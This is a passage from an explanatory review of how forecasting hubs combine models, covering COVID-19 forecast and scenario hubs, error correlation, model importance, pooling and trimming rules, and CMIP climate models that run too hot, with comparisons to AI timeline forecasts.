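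The most accurate case model, LNQ-ens1, was itself a weighted ensemble of three machine-learning models. Its team chose the weights by hand each week, based on the previous week's results. Lopez and colleagues could not tell if the weights explained its success, because the team might also have had better data or better component models. The model forecast through the winter 2020 wave but left the hub in June 2021, so it was never tested on Delta or Omicron.

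### The same test on three flu seasons

CDC later applied the method to FluSight's forecasts of hospital admissions. Frutos and colleagues built six trained ensembles with the 30% cap, using means or medians and training windows of two, four or six weeks. They compared each with the untrained median over the 2022–23 to 2024–25 seasons. The results for national forecasts follow, with the untrained median scoring 1.

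| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median, but none beat it in all three. The ensemble with the largest win had 20% less error than the untrained median in 2024–25 but more than twice its error in 2022–23. If CDC had switched to the winner after each season, it would have done worse than by keeping the untrained median. It would have used the four-week median in 2023–24, which scored 1.11, and the six-week median in 2024–25, which scored 1.08.

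The results were more favorable for states and territories, where the two-week median beat the untrained median in all three seasons, with scores of 0.87, 0.97 and 0.96. The two-week mean did nearly as well. But three seasons are few, and the advantage was small in two of them. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the untrained median until a trained method beats it more consistently. The set of models changed every year, so they couldn't carry weights over from one season to the next, and a trained ensemble has to wait several weeks into each season before it can start.

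Weighting models by performance therefore requires a series of past scores, which AI timelines lack, and models whose skill lasts. A model that has just predicted a burst of AI progress could be like Karlen-pypm in July 2021, which was right about the rise but then missed what came next.

### How many independent models the hub had

Even with perfect weights, averaging can cancel only errors that differ. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of each pair of the hub's case models. A correlation of 1 means the errors always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average within groups was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. They conclude that the hub contained a few families of models instead of dozens of independent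 models. Most teams used the same surveillance data and one of a few standard methods. Climate models have a similar problem, made worse by shared code.

The exact figures are uncertain because sorting models into more groups almost automatically raises the correlation within groups, and because different pairs of models overlapped in different periods. But when Dudley and Eisenberg relaxed their entry rules to admit 58 models and allowed 20 groups, one group still contained 14 models, with an average correlation of 0.86.

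To show how shared errors limit the benefit of averaging, they imagine 28 models that each have an absolute error of 0.95 times the baseline's. They calculate that averaging would reduce this to 0.95/28, or about 0.03, if the errors were unrelated. The correct figure is 0.95/√28, or about 0.18. Averaging N unrelated errors divides their variance by N, but variance is in squared units, so it divides the typical absolute error only by √N.

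The general formula is simple if all the models are unbiased, their errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of n independent models would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the N correlated ones are worth:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

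| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 28 models | Ensemble's error, if each model's is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.90 |

With a correlation of 0.6, 28 models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more of the same kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Halving the correlation would make the 28 models equivalent to nearly twice as many independent ones.

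The formula also comes close to the hub's result. In the evaluation of death forecasts, the median model's absolute error was 0.87 times the baseline's. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 0.68 for the ensemble, and the actual figure was 0.66. The agreement may be partly luck, because the correlation comes from case forecasts and the hub used a median instead of a mean.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts by people and by AI systems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models, all now several generations old, for probabilities on 568 questions with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. For people, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, a crowd of any size would be worth at most five independent people.

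Nobody can measure how correlated the errors of AI timelines are until more of their forecasts resolve, but shared inputs are easier to identify. If several timelines extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, a flaw in those measurements will bias them all in the same direction. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent timelines.

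### Scoring a model by what it adds

If errors overlap this much, the most accurate model may not be the most useful one to include. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) proposes scoring each model by its effect on the ensemble. Its simpler method removes one model, recalculates the ensemble and compares the scores. A model has positive importance if the ensemble scores worse without it.

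Suppose four models forecast 90, 92, 94 and 116 deaths, and 100 occur. The average forecast is 98, so the ensemble's squared error is 4.

| Model left out | Its own error | Average of the other three | Squared error without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | 100.7 | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| 92 | −8 | 100 | 0 | −4 |
| 94 | −6 | 99.3 | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| 116 | +16 | 92 | 64 | +60 |

The ensemble benefits by far the most from its least accurate model, because that model is the only one that errs on the high side. Including the most accurate model makes the ensemble slightly worse.

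Something similar happened in Massachusetts for the week ending on Christmas Day 2021. Of nine models forecasting deaths four weeks ahead, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI did worst, with a WIS of 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. Yet Kim and colleagues found that DELPHI was the most important of the nine that week, because its forecast was much too high while the other eight were all somewhat too low.

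Over longer periods, accuracy and importance mostly went together. Kim and colleagues compared ten models of deaths in the 50 states over 109 weeks, and the two most accurate were also the two most important. Of these, Karlen-pypm added more to the ensemble than BPagano-RtDriven, although its own scores were slightly worse. Five of the ten had negative importance, so removing any one of them would have improved the ensemble. This ensemble took means, and a median would have limited the harm from bad forecasts. The researchers gave a model the worst available score for any forecast it did not submit.

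Leaving out one model at a time can undervalue two good models that are almost identical, because removing either one changes little. Kim and colleagues' other method avoids this by averaging what a model adds to every possible combination of the others. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. By this measure, only two of the ten models had negative importance. The method requires a lot of calculation, because ten models can form 1,023 different ensembles and each extra model roughly doubles that number.

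In *modelimportance*, Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026) present free software that calculates both measures for any hub that uses a common set of data standards. They counted 31 such hubs in March 2026, including some used only for development and training. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect among language models that forecast world events. Removing the model that ranked third on its own hurt the best ensemble more than removing any other model.

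Importance depends on outcomes, so researchers can't yet calculate it for long-range AI timelines, but they can calculate one part of it in advance. For any set of point forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the forecasts minus their average squared distance from that average. In the four-model example, that is 114 − 110 = 4. Calculating the first number requires the outcome, but the second depends only on how much the forecasts disagree. A hub for AI timelines could therefore report from the start which models differ from the rest. It would have to wait for outcomes to learn whether the difference helps, because a wildly inaccurate forecast increases both numbers.

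## The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub: projecting months ahead under stated assumptions

Forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub rarely extended more than four weeks ahead, but health agencies had to plan vaccination campaigns and hospital capacity months in advance. A forecast that far ahead has to put probabilities on what governments will do, how people will behave and how the virus will evolve. In December 2020 modelers set up a second hub, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. Its teams produced scenario projections, which are easier to make because they only describe what would happen if stated assumptions held.

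*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 16 rounds that the hub ran between February 2021 and November 2022. The hub published all but two of them, a practice round and a round whose assumptions the Omicron variant made obsolete before release. In each of the 14 published rounds, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks.

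Nearly every round used a two-by-two design. After talking to health officials and the modeling teams, the organizers chose two factors, called axes, and set two levels for each, which gave four scenarios. An axis could be a decision, such as whether to vaccinate an age group, or an uncertainty, such as how fast a new variant spreads.

### Round 9: vaccinating young children

In September 2021, US regulators were considering whether to allow COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 5 to 11, but nobody had estimated how much this would help the population as a whole. *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years* (Borchering, Mullany et al., 2022) describes how nine teams estimated this in the hub's ninth round. The scenarios varied whether these children were vaccinated from November 1, and whether a hypothetical variant 50% more transmissible than the viruses then circulating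 arrived on November 15.

The organizers fixed a few other assumptions. Young children in each state would take up the vaccine as quickly as 12- to 17-year-olds had, and the vaccine would work as well against the new variant as against Delta, the main variant at the time. Teams made their own assumptions about most other things, including seasonal effects, school contacts and how fast immunity fades. They assumed anywhere from 60% to 95% protection against symptomatic Delta infection. The four scenarios covered two sources of uncertainty, and differences between the teams covered some of the rest.

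Each of the nine teams submitted a probability distribution for every scenario and place in each of 26 weeks. The hub pooled the teams' distributions within each scenario. It did not combine the scenarios, which would have required a probability for each one.

| | No new variant | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 5–11 vaccinated | Scenario A | Scenario C |
| Children aged 5–11 not vaccinated | Scenario B | Scenario D |
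| Cases prevented by vaccination, all ages | 430,000 (7.2%) | 860,000 (10.1%) |
| Hospitalizations prevented, all ages | 47,000 (8.7%) | 93,000 (11.8%) |
| Reduction in deaths, all ages | 9.2% | 12.3% |

To estimate what vaccination would prevent, the researchers compared the two scenarios within each model and then combined the nine differences, rather than subtracting one pooled result from another. This removes some of each model's error, since a model that overestimates how bad the winter will be will probably do so with and without vaccination. The estimates were still uncertain. Without a new variant, the 95% interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction to a 2% increase.

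The hub published its projections on September 22, five weeks before regulators authorized the vaccine. None of the four scenarios came true. By March, 26.3% of the children had received two doses, while the scenarios with vaccination had assumed more than 50%. Cases began to rise in November, although the median projection showed a decline. By late December Omicron was dominant, and it could evade much of people's existing immunity, unlike the hypothetical variant in the scenarios.

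The projections could still help with the decision, because vaccination reduced the expected number of cases with or without a new variant. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) calls crossing a decision with an uncertainty a value-of-information design, because it tests whether the best decision depends on the uncertainty. Six of the hub's first 17 rounds are classified this way, while three crossed two decisions and eight crossed two uncertainties. The classification depends on the audience, because vaccination policy is a decision for a health agency but an uncertainty for a hospital. Similarly, a limit on AI development is a decision for a government but an uncertainty for most forecasters.

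Runge and colleagues also explain how to turn scenario projections into a forecast. Together, the scenarios must cover the important uncertainties, and someone must give each scenario a probability. The forecast is the average of the projections, weighted by those probabilities. The AI Futures Project's dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so turning them into a forecast would also require the probability of a slowdown and a distribution of dates if one happens.

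### Choosing a pooling rule without data

The Forecast Hub switched from means to medians after extreme submissions distorted the mean. The Scenario Modeling Hub couldn't rely on experience in the same way, because a projection for a scenario that never happens can't be checked against an outcome. In their January 2023 paper on combining predictions, Howerton and colleagues argue that a hub in this position should ask why its models disagree. A linear pool is suitable if the models represent competing hypotheses, and a quantile average if they are noisy estimates of the same truth. Using the wrong method could lead officials to overreact to an exaggerated risk or leave them unprepared for a real one.

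The researchers illustrated the argument with a simulated outbreak among 1,000 people. Four models assumed different transmission rates. Two assumed that immunity is permanent, and the other two that it fades after 26 weeks on average. With permanent immunity, the outbreak can't cause more than 1,000 cases. If immunity fades, the disease may die out after the first wave or keep circulating and cause 1,500 to 2,000 cases in a year. The linear pool kept both possibilities. The quantile average moved the higher group of outcomes to between 1,000 and 1,500, which is too many for a single wave and too few for a disease that keeps circulating. The linear pool scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes.

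When the same four models projected the highest number of cases in any one week, the quantile average now scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The peak usually came in the first wave, before immunity had time to fade, so the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Because the same models can represent competing hypotheses for one target and noisy estimates of the same quantity for another, a hub may need different pooling rules for different targets.

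The simulation's conditions favored both rules, because the true transmission rate always lay within the range the models assumed and at least one model was right about immunity. The results show that each rule tends to work when its premise holds, but a real hub has to judge which premise fits its models. The Scenario Modeling Hub's organizers decided that their models were closer to rival hypotheses, and they used a trimmed linear pool from Round 4 onward.

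### Trimming

Trimming makes a linear pool less sensitive to one extreme model and doesn't require past scores. At each possible value, the hub ranks the models' cumulative probabilities, drops the highest and the lowest, and averages the rest. It may drop different models at different values, so a model that is extreme in one part of the range can still contribute elsewhere.

Suppose five teams put the chance of more than 10,000 hospitalizations at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 90%. The plain average is 28%. Trimming the lowest and highest values brings it down to 15%. In the simulated outbreak, when Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unrealistically high transmission rate, the trimmed pool beat the untrimmed one on 69% of outcomes for the weekly peak.

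But like a median, trimming would remove the 90% even if only the fifth team had understood a new variant. This conflicts with the reason for choosing a linear pool, and the conflict is worse with few teams. With nine teams, the hub averages seven probabilities at each value, but with four it averages only the middle two, which is the same as taking the median of all four. So in its smallest rounds, the hub used a rule close to the Forecast Hub's median.

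Hubs can also trim from the inside, dropping the central values and keeping the outer ones. This widens the combined projection and suits models that are overconfident but agree closely with each other.

### Models that are partly rivals and partly noisy copies

Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that real models may disagree for both reasons at once. Models can fall into groups that share a basic assumption, and a hub may then need one rule for combining models within a group and another for combining the groups.

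Suppose six models project hospitalizations over a winter. Four assume that immunity lasts, and their central estimates are 90,000, 95,000, 105,000 and 110,000. The other two assume that it fades, and their central estimates are 190,000 and 210,000. Each model's projection is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10,000. A hospital system wants to know the chance of more than 150,000 hospitalizations.

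| Pooling rule | Chance of more than 150,000 | Most likely number |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 33% | Near 100,000 or 200,000 |
| Trimmed linear pool | 25% | Near 100,000 or 200,000 |
| Quantile average | 5% | About 133,000 |
| Median at each quantile | Almost 0% | About 108,000 |
| Quantile average within each group, then a linear pool of the two groups | 50% | Near 100,000 or 200,000 |

The linear pool gives 33% because two of the six teams assumed that immunity fades. If two more teams joined and made the same assumption, the figure would rise to 50% without any new evidence about immunity. Grouping the models by assumption avoids this, but someone then has to decide how likely each assumption is. The 50% in the last row comes from giving the two groups equal weight.

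The hub also has to know which assumptions to group by. In Round 9, Borchering and colleagues could not identify particular factors that explained why the nine models differed. The two-by-two design helps a little, because making a disputed assumption an axis sets it for every model in a scenario. But setting an assumption in general terms may not be enough. Round 13 specified how long immunity would last on average and how low it could fall, yet the models still disagreed widely because some were very sensitive to exactly how immunity declined.

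AI timeline models would be just as hard to sort. Two models in which AI speeds up AI research may differ only in their data, while a model without that feedback is a real alternative to both.

### Wrong scenarios and wrong models

A projection can miss because the scenario didn't happen, or because the model would have been wrong even if it had. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of error in their November 2023 evaluation.

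The evaluators first checked the scenarios. The organizers had usually chosen two levels for each axis, expecting the true value to fall between them. The evaluators could check 19 of the 28 axes against later data, and the true value fell between the levels for 14 of those. This test can be easy to pass when the levels are far apart. In Round 9, the vaccination levels were zero and more than 50%, so the actual figure of 26.3% fell between them, although neither level was close to it.

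New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 public rounds, a variant not anticipated in the scenarios became dominant before the end of the projection period. The reported average time until this happened was 22 weeks, and the median was 16. The average probably includes rounds that no new variant interrupted. The first four rounds each covered 26 weeks, and an unanticipated variant became dominant after 13, 22, 16 and 13 weeks, respectively.

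To test the models, the evaluators discarded every week after such a variant took over, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For each remaining week, they kept only the scenario whose assumptions were closest to reality, or two scenarios if they couldn't choose between them. They then scored these "plausible scenario-weeks" as if they were forecasts. The table compares the trimmed pool with the individual models, a naive model that assumed no change from current levels, and the Forecast Hub ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts.

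| | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the trimmed pool's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage of the median individual model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Trimmed pool's WIS, if the naive model's is 1 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Trimmed pool's WIS, if the four-week forecast's is 1 | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The individual models were badly overconfident, and pooling them corrected much of this. The pool's intervals were still too narrow, and outcomes fell outside them about four times as often as they should have. Across 42 comparisons, one for each target in each round, the pool scored best in 19 and was among the top three in 39. These ranks are less impressive than they would have been in the Forecast Hub, because each round had so few teams.

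The trimmed pool also did better than both an untrimmed linear pool and the median at each quantile. The untrimmed pool did worse even though its intervals were wider and the trimmed pool's were too narrow, because the WIS penalizes width as well as misses, and one extreme model can add a lot of width in the wrong place. These results support the hub's choice of the trimmed pool, which the organizers had made on theoretical grounds before they had the results.

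The four-week forecasts scored better, as expected given that they used much more recent data for most of the period. But the pool beat them for cases and hospitalizations in the two rounds on the first Omicron wave. The organizers had early data from South Africa when they designed those scenarios, and their assumptions about the variant's transmissibility and severity proved about right.

Projections sometimes failed even when the assumptions were good. The transmissibility levels assumed in Rounds 6 and 7 also fell on either side of Delta's true value, but the models missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, and the pool had its worst scores of the pandemic. The evaluators suggest this happened because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behavior during a lull in early summer. Across all rounds, the median projection identified only 24% of the periods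 when the disease was increasing.

These scores have serious limitations. Only about 31% of scenario-weeks qualified, so most of the projections were never tested. The evaluators also chose the plausible scenarios after they knew what had happened. They acknowledge that this may favor the pool over the forecasts, which had only one chance to be right. They had no good data on compliance with measures like distancing, so they treated every assumption about it as plausible. If their selection had worked perfectly, the plausible scenarios should have scored better than the rest. They did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons, and in the other 18 the pool may have been right for the wrong reasons.

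### Better ways to score a scenario

*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports on the hub's Round 18, in which nine teams projected the year from April 2024 under six scenarios. The scenarios combined three vaccination policies with two rates at which the virus evades immunity. In all six, the pooled projections put the main peak in December or January, but the largest wave peaked in August and the winter wave was smaller. Still, under the vaccination policy that the government adopted, the 95% intervals for weekly deaths covered close to 95% of outcomes. They were wide enough to include a pattern that the median projection had missed.

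All six scenarios assumed that the virus would evade immunity at a steady rate. In reality, a variant that evaded immunity well spread in summer, and one that evaded it poorly spread in winter. Using different steady rates in different scenarios could not correct this shared assumption.

Pooling projections can hide the timing of a wave. The Scenario Modeling Hub (2022) warned in its notes on Round 14 that the ensemble may understate peaks when the models put them at different times. If one model projects 100 admissions in December and 20 in February, and another projects the reverse, both peak at 100, but their average is 60 in each month.

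*Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) rightly advises health departments that a departure from a projection does not show that the model was wrong. In the paper's example, a four-week projection of Michigan's epidemic from April 5, 2021, assumed that nothing would change and gave a median of 14,200 reported cases a day. In retrospect, the data were consistent with a scenario with 45% less transmission. But a modeler who can pick the assumption afterwards will often find one that fits, so such a match is weak evidence that the model works.

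Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, set out the problem as an equation:

projection − outcome = (projection − what the scenario would have produced) + (what the scenario would have produced − outcome)

The left-hand bracket is the model's error, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the scenario not happening. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospitalizations if 80% of people are vaccinated, but only 60% are vaccinated and 1,000 hospitalizations occur. If 80% had been vaccinated, there would have been only 800. The model's projection was therefore 200 too high, but it matches the observed count because the shortfall in vaccination added 200 hospitalizations.

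The 2023 evaluation's method, which scores only the scenarios closest to reality, cannot detect this. Howerton and Lessler, the evaluation's lead and senior authors, now advise against the method in most cases. They compare it with two alternatives. The first is to rerun each model with the conditions that occurred, measure its errors in many places, and use them to estimate its error under the original scenario. The second is to use differences between places to estimate what would have happened under the scenario, for example by comparing hospitalizations in states with high and low vaccination.

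They tested all three methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where they could calculate the true errors. Scoring the closest scenario gave biased results. Rerunning the models recovered the true distribution of errors in 14 of 20 tests, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10. They still usually prefer estimating the missing outcomes, because rerunning a model requires its team to ignore everything learned since the original projection. The simulated tests were easier than real ones because all the models had nearly the right structure.

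Both alternatives require axes that someone can measure afterwards, and enough variation between places. Howerton and Lessler recommend writing the evaluation plan while designing the scenarios. The hub's nineteenth round has two axes that are fairly easy to measure. According to *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (2026), eight teams projected the year from April 2025 under five scenarios. *EpiNarrate* (2026) describes four with a vaccination campaign, either for high-risk people or for everyone eligible, starting in late June or mid-August, and a fifth with no vaccination for comparison.

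AI forecasters could meet the measurement requirement by making their dates conditional on a quantity such as the growth of computing power used in training, rather than on progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which is much harder to check. They could also rerun a timeline model with the growth that actually occurred. But they have no equivalent of 50 states with different conditions. The most advanced AI systems come from a few companies that compete in one world market, so evaluators would have few independent cases for estimating what another scenario would have produced.

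## Climate model intercomparison: shared code, models that ran too hot, and weights

Epidemiologists can check a projection within weeks or months, but climate scientists who project temperatures for 2100 would have to wait decades. They have therefore put more effort into making their models comparable and testing them against the past. They do much of this through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which dozens of models run the same experiments.

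### What CMIP asks of every model

In 1989 the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project gave modeling groups the same record of sea-surface temperatures and asked each to simulate the atmosphere. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first coordinated comparison of physics-based climate models. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) followed in 1995, for models that also simulate the ocean. Its results have been central to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

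To take part, a modeling center must run a set of core experiments called the DECK. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) lists them for the current phase.

| Core experiment | What the center puts into the model | Simulated period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Conditions of 1850, held constant | At least 400 years | Natural variability and drift |
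| Historical | Past greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanoes and sunlight | 1850–2021 | Comparison with observations |
| Atmosphere only | Observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice | 1979–2021 | The 1989 test, updated |
| Gradual increase | Carbon dioxide (CO₂) rises 1% a year | 150 years | Transient climate response |
| Abrupt increase | CO₂ quadruples at once | 300 years | Equilibrium climate sensitivity |
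| Three runs with fixed sea temperatures | 1850 conditions, present-day pollution, or quadrupled CO₂ | 30 years each | Strength of the initial push on the climate |

The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming when CO₂ has doubled, after about 70 years of 1% annual increases. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual warming from a doubling, once the deep ocean has finished warming, and is therefore higher. Every model runs the experiments behind both measures, so researchers can compare how strongly the models respond to the same change, even though neither experiment describes a realistic future.

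Centers must also publish their output with standard variable names and file formats. *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (CMIP International Project Office, 2026) says they must register a description of each model and its components before they can publish anything. The epidemic hubs asked for much less documentation.

The sixth phase of CMIP, CMIP6, went well beyond its core experiments. It endorsed 22 specialized intercomparisons, each with its own experiments and data requests, and many centers rushed to finish everything in time for the IPCC's 2021 report. A consultation found this workload unsustainable, according to Hewitt, Flato and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data*. For CMIP7, the organizers kept the required core small and chose an optional "Assessment Fast Track" of experiments that the next IPCC report is most likely to need. About 40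 other specialized projects can set their own timetables. More than 30 centers expect to contribute over five million gigabytes of data, according to Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*.

In December 2026, CMIP7 is only partly complete. Its data portal was ready for model output in June, and CGIAR's *What's next* (2026) reported that the first results were arriving slowly, with most due in the second half of the year. Researchers discussed early results at a seminar on November 16, announced in EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026). CLIVAR, an international research program on the ocean and climate, has planned an event in January to analyze whatever simulations are available by then, ahead of an IPCC deadline on March 15, 2027. Most of what scientists know about how the models differ therefore still comes from CMIP6.

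Part of the delay came from the shared input data. In February 2026 the CMIP office announced a correction to the historical ozone data, which raised ozone by about 10%, and advised centers that use the data to rerun their historical simulations if they could. Shared inputs make models easier to compare, but a mistake in those inputs can affect many models.

### An ensemble of opportunity

Climate scientists call the CMIP archive an "ensemble of opportunity". A model gets in because some center had the people, money and computers to build it and run the core experiments. The models aren't a random sample of all the defensible ways to represent the climate, so the share of models that give a result isn't the probability of that result.

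*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) lists the transient climate response (TCR) of 31 CMIP6 models. Six of them (19%) have a TCR above 2.4°C. The IPCC's 2021 report puts the chance of a value that high at about 5%. The models come from 21 centers, nine of which supplied two or three each, and both of the UK Met Office's models are among the six. If the Met Office had submitted only one, the share would have fallen to 17% without any change in the evidence about the climate.

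The models' range can also be too narrow. Dunne and colleagues note that observed trends in sea-surface temperature in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the CMIP6 range or outside it. Satellite and ship measurements show slight cooling in the eastern Pacific, where most models simulate warming. In its 2013 report, the IPCC allowed for such shared errors by giving a probability of only about two in three to the range that covered 90% of the models' temperature projections. It chose that probability by judgment, because no formula connects the spread of an ensemble of opportunity to the uncertainty about the real climate.

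AI timeline models are also an ensemble of opportunity. Each exists because a person or small group decided to build it, and people who expect AI to progress quickly may be more inclined to spend months on one.

### Family trees

Like epidemic models, climate models tend to make similar errors, partly because they share code. A state-of-the-art model takes many people years to write, so a new modeling center usually starts from another center's atmosphere or ocean component, and an established one revises its previous model.

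In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti, Masson and Gettelman looked for these relationships in the models' output. They measured how much the models differed in their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall, then built a tree that grouped similar models together. Models that shared an atmosphere component tended to be on the same branch. Most CMIP5 models were also close to their own predecessors, so agreement between successive generations is weaker evidence than it looks.

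In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023), Kuma, Bender and Jönsson used published descriptions to reconstruct the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP's third, fifth or sixth phase. They found 12 main families. Weighting the models by family or ancestry removed part of the difference in average climate sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6, so some of the apparent change between the two generations came from which families had submitted more models.

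Common ancestry doesn't guarantee similar results, though. The Met Office's two models, one of which uses the other as its physical core, have similar TCRs of 2.55 and 2.79°C in Boardman and colleagues' list. But the Norwegian NorESM2 models, which borrow much of their code from the American CESM2, have TCRs of 1.33 and 1.48°C, compared with 2.06 and 1.98°C for the two CESM2 models. A few changes to the treatment of clouds or the ocean can matter more than the code the models share. Centers also change families. The German institute AWI used an atmosphere from Hamburg in its CMIP6 model, but a project report to the German computing center DKRZ says that its CMIP7 model, AWI-ESM3, is hosted at the European consortium EC-Earth except for its ocean component.

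### The models that ran too hot

In the first CMIP6 results, several models warmed much more than their predecessors. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Climate Models* (Zelinka et al., 2020) found an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 1.8 to 5.6°C across 27 models, with ten above 4.5°C. The CMIP5 range was about 2.1 to 4.7°C.

They traced the increase mainly to low clouds outside the tropics. In the newer models, these clouds shrink or become less reflective as the planet warms, so more sunlight gets through. Part of the reason is that modelers corrected an error. Many older models had too much ice and too little liquid water in these clouds. As the simulated climate warmed, the ice turned to water, which made the clouds brighter and slowed the warming. Correcting the balance weakened this effect. If the old error had been offsetting another one, correcting it could make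 a model's sensitivity less realistic even though its clouds had improved.

IPCC authors had relied on the average and range of the models for earlier projections. In 2021 they stopped treating the models as equally plausible, which BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* calls the end of "model democracy". They estimated climate sensitivity from the physics of individual processes, the warming observed since the 19th century and evidence about ancient climates. They didn't count the models' own sensitivities as a separate line of evidence.

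| | Range of CMIP6 models | IPCC's 90% range | IPCC's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient climate response | 1.3 to 3.0°C | 1.2 to 2.4°C | 1.8°C |
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity | 1.8 to 5.6°C | 2.0 to 5.0°C | 3°C |

To turn this into temperature projections, the IPCC took three published studies that had used observed warming to narrow the CMIP6 range, and averaged their lower limits, central estimates and upper limits. It then averaged the results with those of a much simpler climate model, which it had set to match the assessed sensitivities. This was in effect a quantile average, which suits estimates drawn from largely the same simulations and observations.

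The new method gave policymakers a better global figure but didn't help researchers who study floods or crop failures. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that they need daily or local weather, which only the models themselves provide. Lange's *Too Hot To Be True* (2022) warned that impact studies based on CMIP6 show damage earlier, and more of it by 2100, than those based on CMIP5, simply because the models warm faster.

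*Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, urged these researchers to follow the IPCC's lead and, where possible, report what happens at a given level of global warming, such as 2°C, instead of in a given year. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but its weather at 2°C may be as realistic as any other model's. Studies that need dates can leave out models whose TCR falls outside the IPCC's "likely" range of 1.4 to 2.2°C.

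That rule removes ten models from Boardman and colleagues' list, eight for being too sensitive and two for not being sensitive enough. The average TCR falls from 1.97°C for all 31 models to 1.81°C for the remaining 21. The second average is almost exactly the IPCC's best estimate, but this agreement doesn't test the rule, because the accepted range is centered on that estimate.

Screening has since become routine enough to automate. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyzes climate models. When asked to project global temperature, the agent found the literature on models that run too hot and excluded every model with an ECS above 4.5°C. It then evaluated ten models and kept five. The spread of those five cannot represent the chance of high sensitivity, because the agent had already excluded the high-sensitivity models.

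### Weights for accuracy and independence

Screening gives a model a weight of one or zero. A more gradual method, which Reto Knutti and others developed, gives model i a weight proportional to:

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's simulation of the past and observations. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The numerator is larger for more accurate models. The denominator is roughly the number of versions of the model in the ensemble. A completely different model adds almost nothing to it, while an exact copy adds 1, so two identical models each get half the weight one would get alone.

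The researcher has to choose the constants σ_D and σ_S. A small σ_D gives nearly all the weight to a few accurate models, while a large one makes accuracy hardly matter. The constant σ_S sets how similar two models must be before they count as copies.

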